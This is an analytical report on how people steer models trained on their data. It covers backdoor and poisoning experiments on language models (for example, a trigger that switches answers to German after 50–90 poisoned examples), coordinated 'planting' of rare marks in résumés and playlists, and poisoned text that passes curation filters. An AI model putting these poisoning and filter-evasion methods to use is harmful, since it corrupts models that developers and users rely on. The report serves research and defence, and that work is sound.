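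Sellers mostly want to shift a model's general opinion, with no trigger, so that it recommends their brand to everyone. The brand experiment tested almost exactly this and found that a very large effort had a small effect. One well-placed page can change an AI search tool's answer within a day, so sellers have little reason to target training instead. The comments and reviews they write for search engines or customers may enter a training set anyway. Site owners are better placed to influence training, especially if they publish many pages on a subject that few others cover. They control whole documents and may have written much of the text on that subject, even if their share of the web is tiny.

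The loop described at the start differs from both because thousands of applicants put the same keywords in their résumés without planning an attack or adding a trigger. The changed text is common, so the 250-document threshold doesn't apply to it. Freelancer.com's AI tool wrote about 17% of the cover letters sent in the months after its launch, whereas the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment made up less than 0.01% of the training text. Each letter contains only weak and often truthful information, and nothing that spam filters are built to remove.

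Poisoning experiments don't measure how much harm this does. They compare a poisoned model with one trained on clean text, but in hiring the clean text may be years out of date. They also use text that researchers wrote to produce one particular behavior, whereas what a screener learns from applicants' letters depends on the letters' labels.

### A small classifier trained on one firm's files

Placing the text is almost no problem on the direct route, in which a firm retrains its classifier on its own files. A comment on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set, whereas a job application goes straight into the employer's database, and the firm may well train on all of it.

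The closest evidence on amounts comes from fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions and answers, a few of them poisoned so that a trigger would switch the answer to German. At all three sizes, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the trigger work more than 80% of the time. They fitted a formula to the results, under which a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples. The training settings mattered more than the size of the dataset, and the number needed rose from 20 to 90 when they made each example change the model less.

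Many screeners, though, are small models that produce a score, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo is a large language model that writes answers. Clarke and colleagues' experiments include one small classifier, which recognises handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then misread almost all patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, but only 9.8% of other patched digits. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, that share rose to 60.5%. Even in a small classifier, correctly labelled examples don't necessarily dilute the poison and may help extend its effect to other kinds of input.

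In all these experiments, the attacker chose the whole training example, including the label or answer. A job applicant writes only the résumé, and the employer or the old screener determines whether it counts as a success.

Suppose a firm has 10,000 old applications, 10% of which led to an interview, and only 60 of the applicants used a certain odd phrase. If recruiters ignored the phrase and the 60 were typical applicants, about six got an interview, and the new classifier learns to give the phrase no weight. If the old screener favored the phrase and 40 of the 60 got an interview, their success rate is 67%, and a simple classifier that weighs words will learn to reward the phrase. The rate would still be 67% if those 60 were among 100,000 applications, so the number of applications with the phrase matters more than their share of the total, as it does for a backdoor.

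With a common phrase, the share matters again. Suppose 5,000 applicants already call themselves a "team player", and 500 of them got an interview. Adding 60 files that use the phrase, 40 of them with interviews, raises the success rate only from 10% to 10.7%. To change how the classifier weighs the phrase, thousands of applicants would have to use it, and they may do so without any plan.

The firm's software can also stop the odd phrase from having any effect. If it stores only skills and job titles from each résumé, the phrase never reaches the classifier. If it stores the full text but penalises large weights, as the simulated bank did, it will discount a phrase that appears in only a few files. If four of six such files led to interviews, the interview rate would also be 67%, but that could easily be luck.

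An applicant acting alone contributes one file. To teach the classifier a new phrase on purpose, she would have to persuade dozens of others to use it, and enough of them would have to get interviews.

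## Can the people being judged steer the next model together?

Suppose our applicant does persuade others to put the same odd phrase in their résumés. Researchers call it *algorithmic collective action* when many users coordinate changes to their own data to steer a model trained on it. This reverses the game between Jury and Contestant, because here people anticipate how the firm will learn from their data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory.

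### How large the group has to be

A group that makes up a fraction α of the users agrees on a change to its data, and the firm trains on that data along with everyone else's. The group may want to *plant a signal*, so that the model links a chosen mark, such as an unusual phrase, to a chosen label, such as "interview". Or it may want to *erase a signal*, so that the model ignores a feature such as a gap in employment.

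For planting, success S is the chance that a randomly chosen person would get the chosen label after adding the mark. If members can set both their text and their labels, and the firm learns perfectly from the mixed data, then

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ.

- (1 − α)/α is the number of outsiders for each member.
- ξ is the share of ordinary files that already contain the mark.
- Δ is the largest lead that another label has over the chosen one among those files. If 90% of them ended in rejection and 10% in an interview, Δ is 0.8.

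Under the formula, the model gives each marked résumé the label with the most support in the data. The group fails to get its chosen label only where outsiders' data favors another label over it by at least as much as the group's own contribution. If few outsiders use the mark, their data has little weight, so the group can fail on only a small share of résumés.

Here are some invented cases, all with Δ = 0.8:

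| Group's share of users, α | Ordinary files with the mark, ξ | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 1% | None |

Making the mark ten times rarer helps more than recruiting five times as many members. If nobody else uses the mark, the formula predicts complete success even for a group of one, but only because it assumes the firm learns perfectly, whereas a real model needs more than one example.

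Job applicants can't set their own labels, but Hardt and colleagues also cover groups that can change only their text. Members who already have the chosen label add the mark, and the rest leave their files alone. Suppose every kind of résumé has at least a 10% chance of the chosen label. A group that makes up 0.5% of the data then has no guarantee of success if the mark appears in 0.1% of ordinary files, but is guaranteed at least 82% success if it appears in 0.01%. This works for freelancers who know which skills their profiles list, but job applicants would have to know who was going to get an interview before they applied.

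Erasing a signal takes far more people than planting one. Suppose knowing about an employment gap changes the probability of a label by one percentage point on average. A group of 10% could then guarantee that the model ignores the gap for 82% of people, but a group of 1% could guarantee nothing. The members would also have to change their labels and know a good deal about everyone else's data. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that a group can plant a mark nobody else uses, but to erase a link it has to outweigh all the ordinary files that support it.

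### Trials with résumés and playlists

Hardt and colleagues tested planting on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés. They trained a small language model to predict which IT jobs, such as database administrator or web developer, each résumé fitted. They treated a random sample of the résumés as the members' and marked each one by adding a rare type of dash after every 20 words.

When the researchers changed both text and labels, altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés was enough to make the model assign the chosen job to almost any new résumé with the dashes. When they changed only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen label, or roughly 275 to 1,250, depending on the job. Even then, the model included the chosen job among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. More training made the model easier to steer, as the theory predicts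 for a firm that learns better.

This is technically a backdoor, and the numbers are of the same order as the 250 documents that planted one in a language model. The experiment covers the third and fourth steps of the loop, with the researchers acting as the users. The setup also favours the group, because the firm did not look for the dashes or remove them.

A model that learns from sequences doesn't need labels. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who add one new song to their own playlists. The model was a public version of the one the streaming service Deezer uses to suggest the next song, and they trained it on 980,000 Spotify playlists.

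In a simulation with about 200 altered playlists, the song's position determined whether it was recommended. Putting it in the same early position in each one led to no recommendations, but putting it straight after the rarest song in each playlist got it recommended to about one in 220 listeners, or 23 times its share of the training data. At best, a song gained 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often. Nearly half the songs in the data appear only once, so a single placement can decide what the model learns to play after one of them.

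Fans would need to know which songs are rare. Using public streaming counts, a group with 1% of the playlists got more than 85% of the gain it would have had with full information. But the test used stored data from 2010 to 2017. No streaming service has run it on live listeners, who might skip the song and so train the next model not to recommend it.

### Mistakes and rival groups

Real groups follow instructions less exactly than a program does. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé test with some members inserting the wrong character or putting the right one in the wrong place. In the worst cases, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group of 0.25% in which one member in ten made mistakes did better than a group of 0.5% in which four in ten did.

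Groups can also spoil each other's work without knowing it. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, had two groups plant different rare characters to get different jobs. Each succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone, but success fell to about 25% when both acted. The likely cause was the software that splits text into tokens. It turned both characters into the same token, so the model was trained to link that token to two different jobs. Neither group could have foreseen this without knowing which software the firm used. With another pair of characters, the second group did no harm and sometimes helped.

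Battiloro and colleagues give guarantees of success for any number of groups. Groups that plant the same mark for the same label count as one large group. Groups whose marks don't overlap benefit only from their own size, and groups of similar size that want different labels for the same mark cancel each other out. In one set of calculations, where four groups together controlled 40% of the data, the average guaranteed success for groups of similar size was 97% when all four wanted the same label and close to zero when each wanted a different one.

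They then trained ordinary classifiers on synthetic and US census data that two groups had altered. One method, which combines many decision trees, met the guarantee in all 60 set-ups, while a simpler method missed it in two. However, the guarantee was too weak to be informative in 17 of the 60, and the two groups together held 30% of the data. So the framework is more useful for showing how groups affect each other than for working out how many people an organiser needs to recruit.

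### Privacy and the choice to retrain

A firm may weaken collective action by protecting its users' privacy. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the result of training. A common method caps each example's effect on the parameters and adds random noise. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on four kinds of data, including résumés. The stricter the privacy limit, the larger the group had to be to succeed almost every time.

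The noise also made the firm's own model less accurate. Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm couldn't shut out a group this way without making its product uncompetitive. They suggest that a firm could use privacy as a pretext for weakening its users' influence, but found no evidence that any firm has. Members may want some privacy too, since a firm that can identify them could punish them.

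All of this assumes that the firm trains on the altered data. Users rarely control that, as Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026) point out in *Test-Time Collective Action*. A firm that notices a campaign can go back to data from before it started.

### Campaigns by workers and writers

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) collects 30 real cases of people acting together in response to an algorithm. In many, people share information, such as Uber drivers telling each other whether a promised high-pay area pays well. In others, people try to change what the system does at that moment.

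The best documented campaign is #DeclineNow, which two drivers for the US food delivery company DoorDash started in October 2019. They had noticed that when one driver turned down an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more. They asked drivers to refuse anything under $7, when the minimum was $3. If each refusal adds 25 cents, as the two suggested it might, a $3 order needs 16 refusals to reach $7, and any driver outside the campaign can take it before then.

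In Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*, members of the #DeclineNow forum claim that refusing orders together significantly raised their average pay per order. Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021) reports that the forum had 40,000 members by April 2021, but that there was no reliable way to measure the effect on pay. DoorDash replied that drivers are free to refuse orders but that coordinated refusals slow deliveries down.

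Sigg and colleagues simulated the campaign and found that average pay across all drivers always rose. But when drivers far outnumbered orders, members earned less than they would have by staying out, because outsiders took the orders that members had made more valuable. Working in shifts would help because fewer drivers would compete at any one time.

Hardt and colleagues describe the same problem for groups that steer a trained model. Suppose full success is worth 1 to each person, each member gives up 0.1 to join, and people who stay out get 80% of the benefit anyway. Joining is then better than staying out only once the group succeeds more than half the time, so the first members lose out unless someone compensates them.

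In Sigg and colleagues' model, #DeclineNow acts on a fixed pay rule rather than a trained model. The higher offers last only as long as drivers keep refusing the low ones.

In 2023, a group of US fan-fiction writers targeted training itself by publishing irreverent stories to confuse the services that collect text for AI companies. Sigg and colleagues list this protest but give no measure of its effect on a model. The effect was probably very small, because the writers wanted to make the training text worse in general rather than plant a trigger. If the stories were readable, they may even have been good training text.

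The evidence that coordinated users can change a trained model comes from researchers who altered a dataset and trained models on it themselves. The quick successes on the live web, such as the hot-dog hoax, involved AI search answers, which can change without any training.

### Is it fair to steer a model this way?

People a model judges usually have no say in how it works. If it treats them badly, they often have to wait for the firm to fix it, and the firm may see no reason to. Supporters of collective action argue that these people's data is the one thing the firm needs from them, so they can reasonably use it as leverage, as workers use their labour in a strike. Karan and colleagues add that security researchers call such users "attackers" and the firm a "defender", and so assume that the firm's system is good for everyone.

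Critics can object that the remedy may harm other people, even if the users' grievance is real. Suppose 1,000 equally good applicants compete for 100 interviews, and 50 of them belong to a group whose mark guarantees an interview. The members get 50 interviews instead of the expected five, and everyone else's chance falls from 10% to about 5%. The firm still fills its 100 places with equally good applicants, so nearly all of the harm falls on the other applicants, who have no more say over the screener than the members do.

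Supporters can reply that the starting point wasn't fair either. In Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's data, 80% of recommendations went to 10% of artists. The recommendations the promoted song gained came from songs at every level of popularity, and no other artist suffered disproportionately. That is a good answer for music, where a small loss spread over thousands of songs hardly affects any of them, but a much weaker one for hiring, where somebody loses a whole interview.

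The other main objection is that the method favours well-organised groups, whether or not they have been treated badly. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that a star's fans, or one person with many playlists, could use their technique to widen the star's lead. Group discipline also has drawbacks. #DeclineNow's moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 minimum, and some drivers complained of bullying. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, told Bloomberg News that the shaming may have contributed to whatever success the campaign had. People who are isolated, busy or new to a platform are the least likely to join such a group, though many of them have the most to complain about.

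The reply is that organised interests already shape these systems. Companies pay for search optimisation and some buy fake reviews, so a rule against coordination that mostly stopped ordinary users would leave the professionals with even more influence. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner suggest limiting members to one small change per playlist, and only on playlists they really use, which might separate ordinary users from professionals. That limit would exclude fake accounts but still allow the star's fans to coordinate.

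The goal matters as much as the method. A group that got a screener to ignore employment gaps would help everyone with a gap, including people unaware of the campaign. The change could still do harm if gaps predicted something the employer needed to know, but the group could at least defend its aim in public. A group that plants a secret dash helps only those who know about it, and it makes the model treat the dash as evidence of a skill. Unfortunately, the dash trick takes perhaps a hundred people, while erasing the penalty for gaps could take a tenth of all users, as well as control that applicants don't have over the labels.

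## How should a model be retrained on data from people who adapt to it?

A firm that retrains a screener controls the labels. Good labels take time, because someone has to read each application carefully or wait to see how each hire turns out. The old model's decisions are already available, so firms are tempted to use those instead.

### Labels from the last model

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, work out what happens when a firm retrains on such model-labelled data every year while applicants adapt. In their running example, applicants to a college know the previous year's rule and change their features to meet it, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. The old model labels these applicants, and the college adds the labels to its training set along with a few from human experts. It then trains the next model on everything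 it has collected.

In this theory, people adapt honestly. A student who raises her grades becomes more likely to be qualified, so cheating doesn't cause the problems that follow.

Xie and Zhang illustrate this with a small example. The training set starts with four people, two of them labelled qualified. Four new applicants then adapt to the current rule. Three are now qualified and one still isn't, but all four meet the rule, so the model labels them all qualified. Human experts label two more people, one as qualified and one as not. The share of positive labels has risen from 2 of 4 to 7 of 10. With correct labels it would still have risen to 6 of 10, because applicants did improve, but the model's one mistake added a seventh positive label.

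A model trained on this set accepts more people. Next year's applicants face a lower bar, so more of them clear it, and the model again labels all of those who do as qualified. Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate keeps rising as the college retrains. If there are too few human labels for each model label, the rate tends to 100%. They have no general formula for this threshold, but in their simulations, acceptance climbed towards 100% with one human label for every 20 from the model.

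True qualification can fall at the same time, because when the bar is lower, fewer people have a reason to improve, and those who do don't need to improve as much. Whether qualification falls depends on how applicants' features are distributed and how steeply qualification rises with those features. It never falls below its level before anyone adapted.

The experts' errors also affect the gap between the share of people accepted and the share qualified. When the experts are accurate or too generous, the gap widens over time under the conditions that make the qualified share fall. When they are too strict, the gap narrows at first, because their strictness offsets the model's tendency to accept too many people, but it may widen again later.

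Besides honest adaptation, these proofs assume that the rule is linear, the model fits its training labels perfectly, a higher value on any feature makes a person more likely to be qualified, and the experts label people who have not yet adapted. Having the experts label adapted applicants instead doesn't help, because acceptance is then at least as high in every round. Xie and Zhang also ran simulations on synthetic, credit and income data, some of which broke their assumptions, and the trends were similar. All the simulations used a formula to generate the applicants' responses, and none involved text.

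Xie and Zhang's remedy, *refined retraining*, changes how the model labels people. Suppose 100 applicants each have an estimated 70% chance of being qualified. The usual procedure labels all 100 as qualified because they are above the cut-off. Refined retraining instead labels each applicant at random, with a 70% chance of "qualified", so about 70 receive that label. Xie and Zhang prove that the training data then keep the relationship between features and qualification found in the experts' labels, which stops the upward drift. In simulations on three datasets, the gap between acceptance and qualification rates stayed at about the size of the experts' bias.

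If the experts underrate one group, this method can't remove their bias, and the group stays at a disadvantage for as long as the firm retrains this way. Ordinary retraining with few human labels eventually ends the disparity, but only because the model comes to accept everyone in both groups.

Any screener that outputs a probability could use refined retraining, and it takes almost no extra work. For text, though, its assumption that people adapt honestly is a serious weakness. Suppose a chatbot now gives everyone the wording that used to indicate a 70% chance of being qualified, and only 40% of the people who use that wording are now qualified. The refined procedure would still label about 70 of every 100 as qualified. On Freelancer.com, it would have kept labeling applicants as if a tailored letter had its old value after that value had disappeared. A firm needs labels that don't come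 from the model to notice the change.

### The people a firm never accepted

Real outcomes are the obvious alternative, but a firm sees them only for people it accepted, as with the bank loans mentioned earlier. Statisticians call these *selective labels*, because the firm's past decisions determine which labels exist. Human experts won't necessarily label the remaining people accurately. Xie and Zhang point out that experts may underrate a group because few of its members were accepted before, so the experts have seen few of them succeed.

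Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer hires 100 of 1,000 applicants a year. Half of the applicants send a tailored letter, and the screener recommends only those. Of the 100 hires, 60 do well. The employer doesn't know how the 500 applicants who sent plain letters would have done. If it records them as failures, the next screener learns that a plain letter predicts failure. If it leaves them out, the next screener has no plain letters to learn from.

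The employer can repair this by accepting a small random share of the people the screener would reject. Suppose it gives 10 of its 100 places to applicants drawn at random from the 500. If six of the ten do well, tailoring may not matter. When the employer trains the next model, each of the ten should count 50 times, since each represents 50 people. The draw has to be random because if recruiters picked the ten who looked most promising, the results would overstate how well the other 490 would have done.

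Ten people are far too few to settle the question, because the margin of error on a 60% success rate would be about 30 percentage points either way. It would be about 10 points with 100 people and about 3 with 1,000. An employer that reserved ten places a year would need a decade to reach 100 people. A vendor that persuaded 100 employers to do the same could reach 1,000 in a year, if the jobs were similar enough to pool the results.

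The employer's loss from random hiring depends on whether the screener was right. If the people it rejects would succeed only 30% of the time, the ten places yield three good hires a year instead of six. If they would succeed 60% of the time, the employer loses nothing. In lending the loss can be much larger, because a bad loan costs the bank money and leaves the borrower with a default. Interviewing randomly chosen applicants instead of hiring them is cheaper, but then the label is only the interviewer's opinion.

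Labels for rejected cases are easier to get in content moderation, because a moderator can read a blocked message without letting anyone else see it. The platform also needs to label a random sample of the messages that nobody flagged, because those include the successful evasions. If one in 1,000 of those messages breaks the rules, moderators would have to read 10,000 to find about ten violations.

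The case for random acceptance rests on sampling theory, and none of the studies described here has tried the method on adapted résumés, reviews or posts. It would probably help most with applicants who still write their own letters. It also has to continue with each new model, because this year's lottery only shows how people write for this year's model.

### Building the cost of gaming into the model

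Retraining responds only after people have changed their behaviour. A firm could instead choose a rule by estimating beforehand how people will respond to it, as the player called Jury does in strategic classification. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tried this with 1,557 people in Kenya in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They believe it is the first such test under real manipulation.

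Lenders in Kenya often decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. The researchers could not legally make loans to their participants, so they built an app that recorded phone use in the same way and paid rewards each week. In some weeks participants didn't have to do anything, and in others the app paid them to change one randomly chosen behaviour, for example by offering 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call they received.

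The researchers used these offers to measure how hard it is for people to change each behaviour. They assumed, and roughly confirmed, that a person changes a behaviour in proportion to the reward and in inverse proportion to how hard it is to change. They estimated that a reward of one cent per text or call would lead an average person to send nearly 30 extra texts a week but make only about two extra calls. Complex measures, such as how much a person's talk time varied, were harder to change than simple ones, such as the average length of a call.

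If everyone shifted their behaviour by the same amount, the firm could subtract that shift and lose nothing. The damage comes from differences in how easily people can change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, so a high score could mean either that a person is the kind the firm is looking for or that they are good at gaming the model.

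The researchers then trained two kinds of linear model to predict traits such as income and intelligence. They fitted the ordinary model to how people used their phones when nothing depended on it, and the *strategy-robust* model to how people would use their phones once the model was rewarding them, according to the estimated costs. For income, the ordinary model deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. The robust model cut the deduction for texts by nearly three quarters, because texts are easy to manipulate, but cut the payment for calls by only 13%. It also added a small deduction for texts in the evening.

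In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, for instance, that they had a high income. Some were told only the goal, while others also saw the full formula and a calculator that showed how much each change would earn them. The table shows how far payments typically were from what each person's true trait warranted, averaged over all the traits.

| Situation | Ordinary model | Strategy-robust model |
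|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rewards, with the rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rewards, with the rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust model was slightly worse than the ordinary model on natural behaviour, as expected. When the rule was secret, the two were too close to separate. Once people knew the rule, the robust model's error was 11% lower than the ordinary model's. Disclosure raised the ordinary model's error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3% increase for the robust model, but their baseline is the ordinary model's error when the rule was secret. Compared with the robust model's own error when the rule was secret, the increase was about 11%.

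This is field evidence, with real people and real money, and is much stronger than a simulation. But both models had little accuracy to lose, because phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. People also gamed the ordinary model far less than the researchers' estimates implied. The researchers had predicted that disclosure would raise its error to $7.78.

A firm that doesn't want to run weeks of paid experiments could estimate the costs from a survey of hypothetical questions instead. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) evaluate this option in their online appendix. For income, the survey-based model captured about four fifths of the predicted gain from using the measured costs, but for intelligence it captured none. These results are predictions from their model of behaviour, and they did not deploy the survey-based rules.

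Nobody has tried the method on text. An employer could in principle pay people to revise their résumés and record which changes they make. With a chatbot, nearly all changes of wording would take almost no effort, so a robust screener would put little weight on wording and more on things that are hard to fake, such as a verified work history. Employers on Freelancer.com had moved in that direction without any formula. The method also needs a list of features fixed in advance, and it can't estimate how much effort it takes to add a phrase that nobody has thought of yet.

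### Keeping the earlier data

When a firm retrains, it can use only the latest data or also keep data collected under earlier models. Keeping the older data can steady a model that overshoots. Suppose the right weight for a phrase on a résumé is 1 when nobody fakes it, and each unit of weight leads enough people to fake it that the right weight falls by 1.1. A firm that starts from 0 and retrains on only the latest data gets weights of 0, 1, −0.1, 1.11 and −0.22, and the swings keep growing. If it averages the last two datasets, it gets 0, 1, 0.45, 0.20, 0.64 and 0.54, and the weight settles at about 0.48. Averaging works here because the errors alternate in direction. If the feedback always pushed the weight upwards, averaging would slow the growth but not stop it.

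*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that training on past datasets as well as the newest one brings a general but modest gain when people respond to a model's predictions. The guarantee for ordinary retraining requires a ratio like the εβ/γ of the earlier theory to be below 1. With the average of the last two datasets, the ratio only has to be below about 1.155. The paper also proves that, in the setting of Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, there are some populations for which no mixture of past datasets can reduce the ratio that governs how fast retraining settles by more than half.

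In a simulation that used credit data and invented responses, training on two datasets instead of one nearly halved the change in the model's loss when people reacted to the model, especially in the early rounds. Adding more past datasets helped further, but each addition helped less, and the time and memory needed kept growing.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenya paper, has a harsher simulation, with settings chosen to show how ordinary methods can fail. In it, retraining on the latest data alone never settled. Retraining on all past data reduced the deployed model's squared error from 3,961 to 626 after one retraining, 8.4 after two and 2.1 after 100. The strategy-robust model's error started at 1.9. With badly wrong costs, it started at 10.8 and fell to 2.5 after two retrainings. A firm with only a rough idea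 of the costs could therefore avoid the very large early errors by starting with the strategy-robust model, then retraining on all the data it collects.

All of this assumes that people change their behavior only in response to the model. But cover letters on Freelancer.com changed when ChatGPT arrived, which made the old records misleading. A firm that pools its history should check whether the old link between text and outcomes still holds, for example by accepting some applicants at random. The closest evidence on text is Kang and colleagues' moderation test, in which a detector trained on all the earlier disguises as well as the newest did better than one trained only on the newest. But nobody in that test adapted to the retrained detector.

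### Secrecy or disclosure

Many firms hide their rules to prevent gaming. In a study in Kenya this worked, at least for a while. When participants had to guess the rule, only 38.5% of the measured changes in their behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% once they were told it.

But participants in the experiment had little chance to learn the secret formulas. The researchers made sure that nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later faced the secret version, and participants had only weeks to work it out. In real use, people can infer a secret formula from the decisions it produces. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a lender's approvals for months with 30 SIM cards, worked out the pattern and took $30,000 in a day.

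A firm can do worse when people partly know its rule than when they know it fully. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the extra error a firm makes when people have to infer its rule instead of reading it. When the school that counts books published its cut-off of 150, every qualified family bought enough books to get in and every decision was right. Suppose the school hides the cut-off and families conclude from their friends' results that it is 148. Those who buy books stop at 148, so the school rejects them all, turning away 49 qualified families because of an error of two books.

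Keeping the cut-off secret can also reduce errors. If the school naively sets the cut-off at 101 and families believe it is 99, those who buy books stop at 99 and the school correctly rejects them. Publishing the cut-off would have let in 49 unqualified families. So in this example secrecy makes a naive rule more accurate but a careful one much less accurate. Secrecy didn't do the same damage to the robust model in Kenya, perhaps because payments rose smoothly with the prediction, so nobody could lose everything by just missing a cut-off.

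Ghalme and colleagues support their proofs with experiments on synthetic data and loan requests, in which keeping the model secret could greatly increase its prediction error. Secrecy also disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who have fewer friends' results to learn from.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a firm that updates its rule after each applicant, while applicants see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. They prove that hiding the current rule can multiply the firm's mistakes. One multiplier grows with the length of people's memories, and reaches ten if each older rule counts for 90% as much as the one after it. The other is the number of different starting profiles that people can alter to look identical. For résumés that number could be very large, since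 a chatbot can make very different people sound alike. These are worst-case results for updating methods that use no randomness, they assume that some rule available to the firm would make no mistakes, and the paper presents no data to accompany them.

None of this work involves text. A firm may not be free to keep its rule secret anyway, since European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. And a vendor that shows applicants how well they match a job before they apply, as Eightfold does, has already revealed much of its rule. It would be safer to choose a rule that works reasonably well when people know it, and to treat any secrecy as temporary.

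### Rewarding improvement over gaming

A firm can influence whether people game their scores or improve. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people who face a cut-off can game their score, improve for real or do nothing. Gaming is easier, but improvement tends to raise the score by more and also makes the person qualified.

In an invented exam, for example, cheating takes little effort and adds up to 5 points, while studying takes more effort and adds up to 20. With a pass mark of 60, students who would otherwise score 55 to 59 cheat, because that is enough to pass. Those at 40 to 54 study, because cheating wouldn't get them there, and those below 40 give up. If the school raises the pass mark to 65, a student at 57 has to study to pass. The students who cheat are now those at 60 to 64, who are more likely to know the material already, but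 students at 40 to 44 no longer have a reason to try.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove a more general version, in which the effects of cheating and studying are uncertain. A firm acting purely in its own interest sets a stricter cut-off if it anticipates these choices, and more people improve as a result. Ordinary retraining on model-labelled data instead lowers the cut-off every year and weakens the reason to improve. In their simulations based on US credit-score statistics, a fairness rule could reduce a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if the firm ignored how people adapt. A firm that anticipated this adaptation could meet the same rule and preserve the incentive.

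They have not tried this on text either, and it would be difficult there because a higher cut-off encourages improvement only if improving raises the score by more than gaming does. A résumé screener that looks for the word "SQL" adds the same amount to the score whether the applicant took a three-month course or just typed the word. Gaming therefore takes less effort and works just as well, however high the employer sets the cut-off. Taking the course raises the score by more only if the employer also scores something that typing can't produce, such as the result of a supervised test.

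## Which curation practices keep manipulated text from shaping the next model?

A firm that retrains its own screener can choose where its labels come from. In pretraining, a language model learns from the text itself, so the developer mainly chooses which text to include, in what form and how many times. These choices are part of *curation*, which means choosing, filtering, labelling and weighting training data.

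Most open collections of web text go through similar stages. Software extracts the main text of each page, drops pages in unwanted languages, filters the rest by features such as length and symbols, and removes near-copies. Some developers add a classifier that scores each page's quality. Engineers built these stages to remove menus, spam and broken pages, not to detect well-written text that is meant to manipulate.

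### Quality filters

Quality filters score a document's form. A résumé that falsely lists SQL reads just as well as one that lists it truthfully, and a hotel's fake review may be better written than a real guest's. The filters also score whole documents, so a short planted comment hardly changes the score of a long page, as the HalfLife tests showed.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fluent but false text gets through curation filters. The team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors for website owners to feed to AI crawlers. Three researchers checked 322 samples by hand and found errors in 68%, such as a baseball team that doesn't exist or code that does the opposite of what it should. The team then ran the text through copies of the filters used to build three open training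 datasets, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM.

| Text | Kept by FineWeb's filters | Kept by C4's | Kept by DCLM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

If every ordinary web page that passed the filters was in English, the poison passed FineWeb's filters less often than ordinary English text and C4's about as often. Only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English, so under that assumption FineWeb kept about 31% of the English pages and C4 about 54%. The poison passed more often than ordinary pages in two of the three columns, but the rates for ordinary pages include those in other languages.

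Most of the poisoned text that the filters removed failed a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter and doesn't test for manipulation. Poison Fountain imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removed real documentation even more often than the poisoned text. DCLM's trained quality classifier, tested separately, rated 42.6% of the poisoned text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

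The filters for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, kept 93.6% of the poisoned code, nearly as much as the 95.0% they kept of unfiltered code from GitHub. The defective share of the poisoned code was about two thirds both before and after filtering.

Filters catch undisguised poisoned text. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), the researchers did not try to disguise their poisoned texts, and a quality classifier rated all of them as low quality.

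Disguising text from filters can take very little effort. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page layout of a blogger's *tarpit*, a trap that feeds crawlers endless meaningless generated pages. FineWeb's filters kept 16.4% of the rebuilt pages when the paragraphs lacked closing punctuation and 91.9% when they had it.

Filtering whole documents also discards a lot of good text that is on messy pages. In *FLUX* (2026), a standard set of these filters removed 44.8% of the tokens. The model trained on the rest did better on tests, so the filters were still worth using.

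A filter that checked facts would come closer to solving the problem. When Zhang and colleagues had six language models look for the errors in Poison Fountain's output, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human checkers' agreement with each other was 0.92. Better models may close that gap for code and public facts, but a résumé alone doesn't show whether the applicant can use SQL.

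### Duplicates and rewriting

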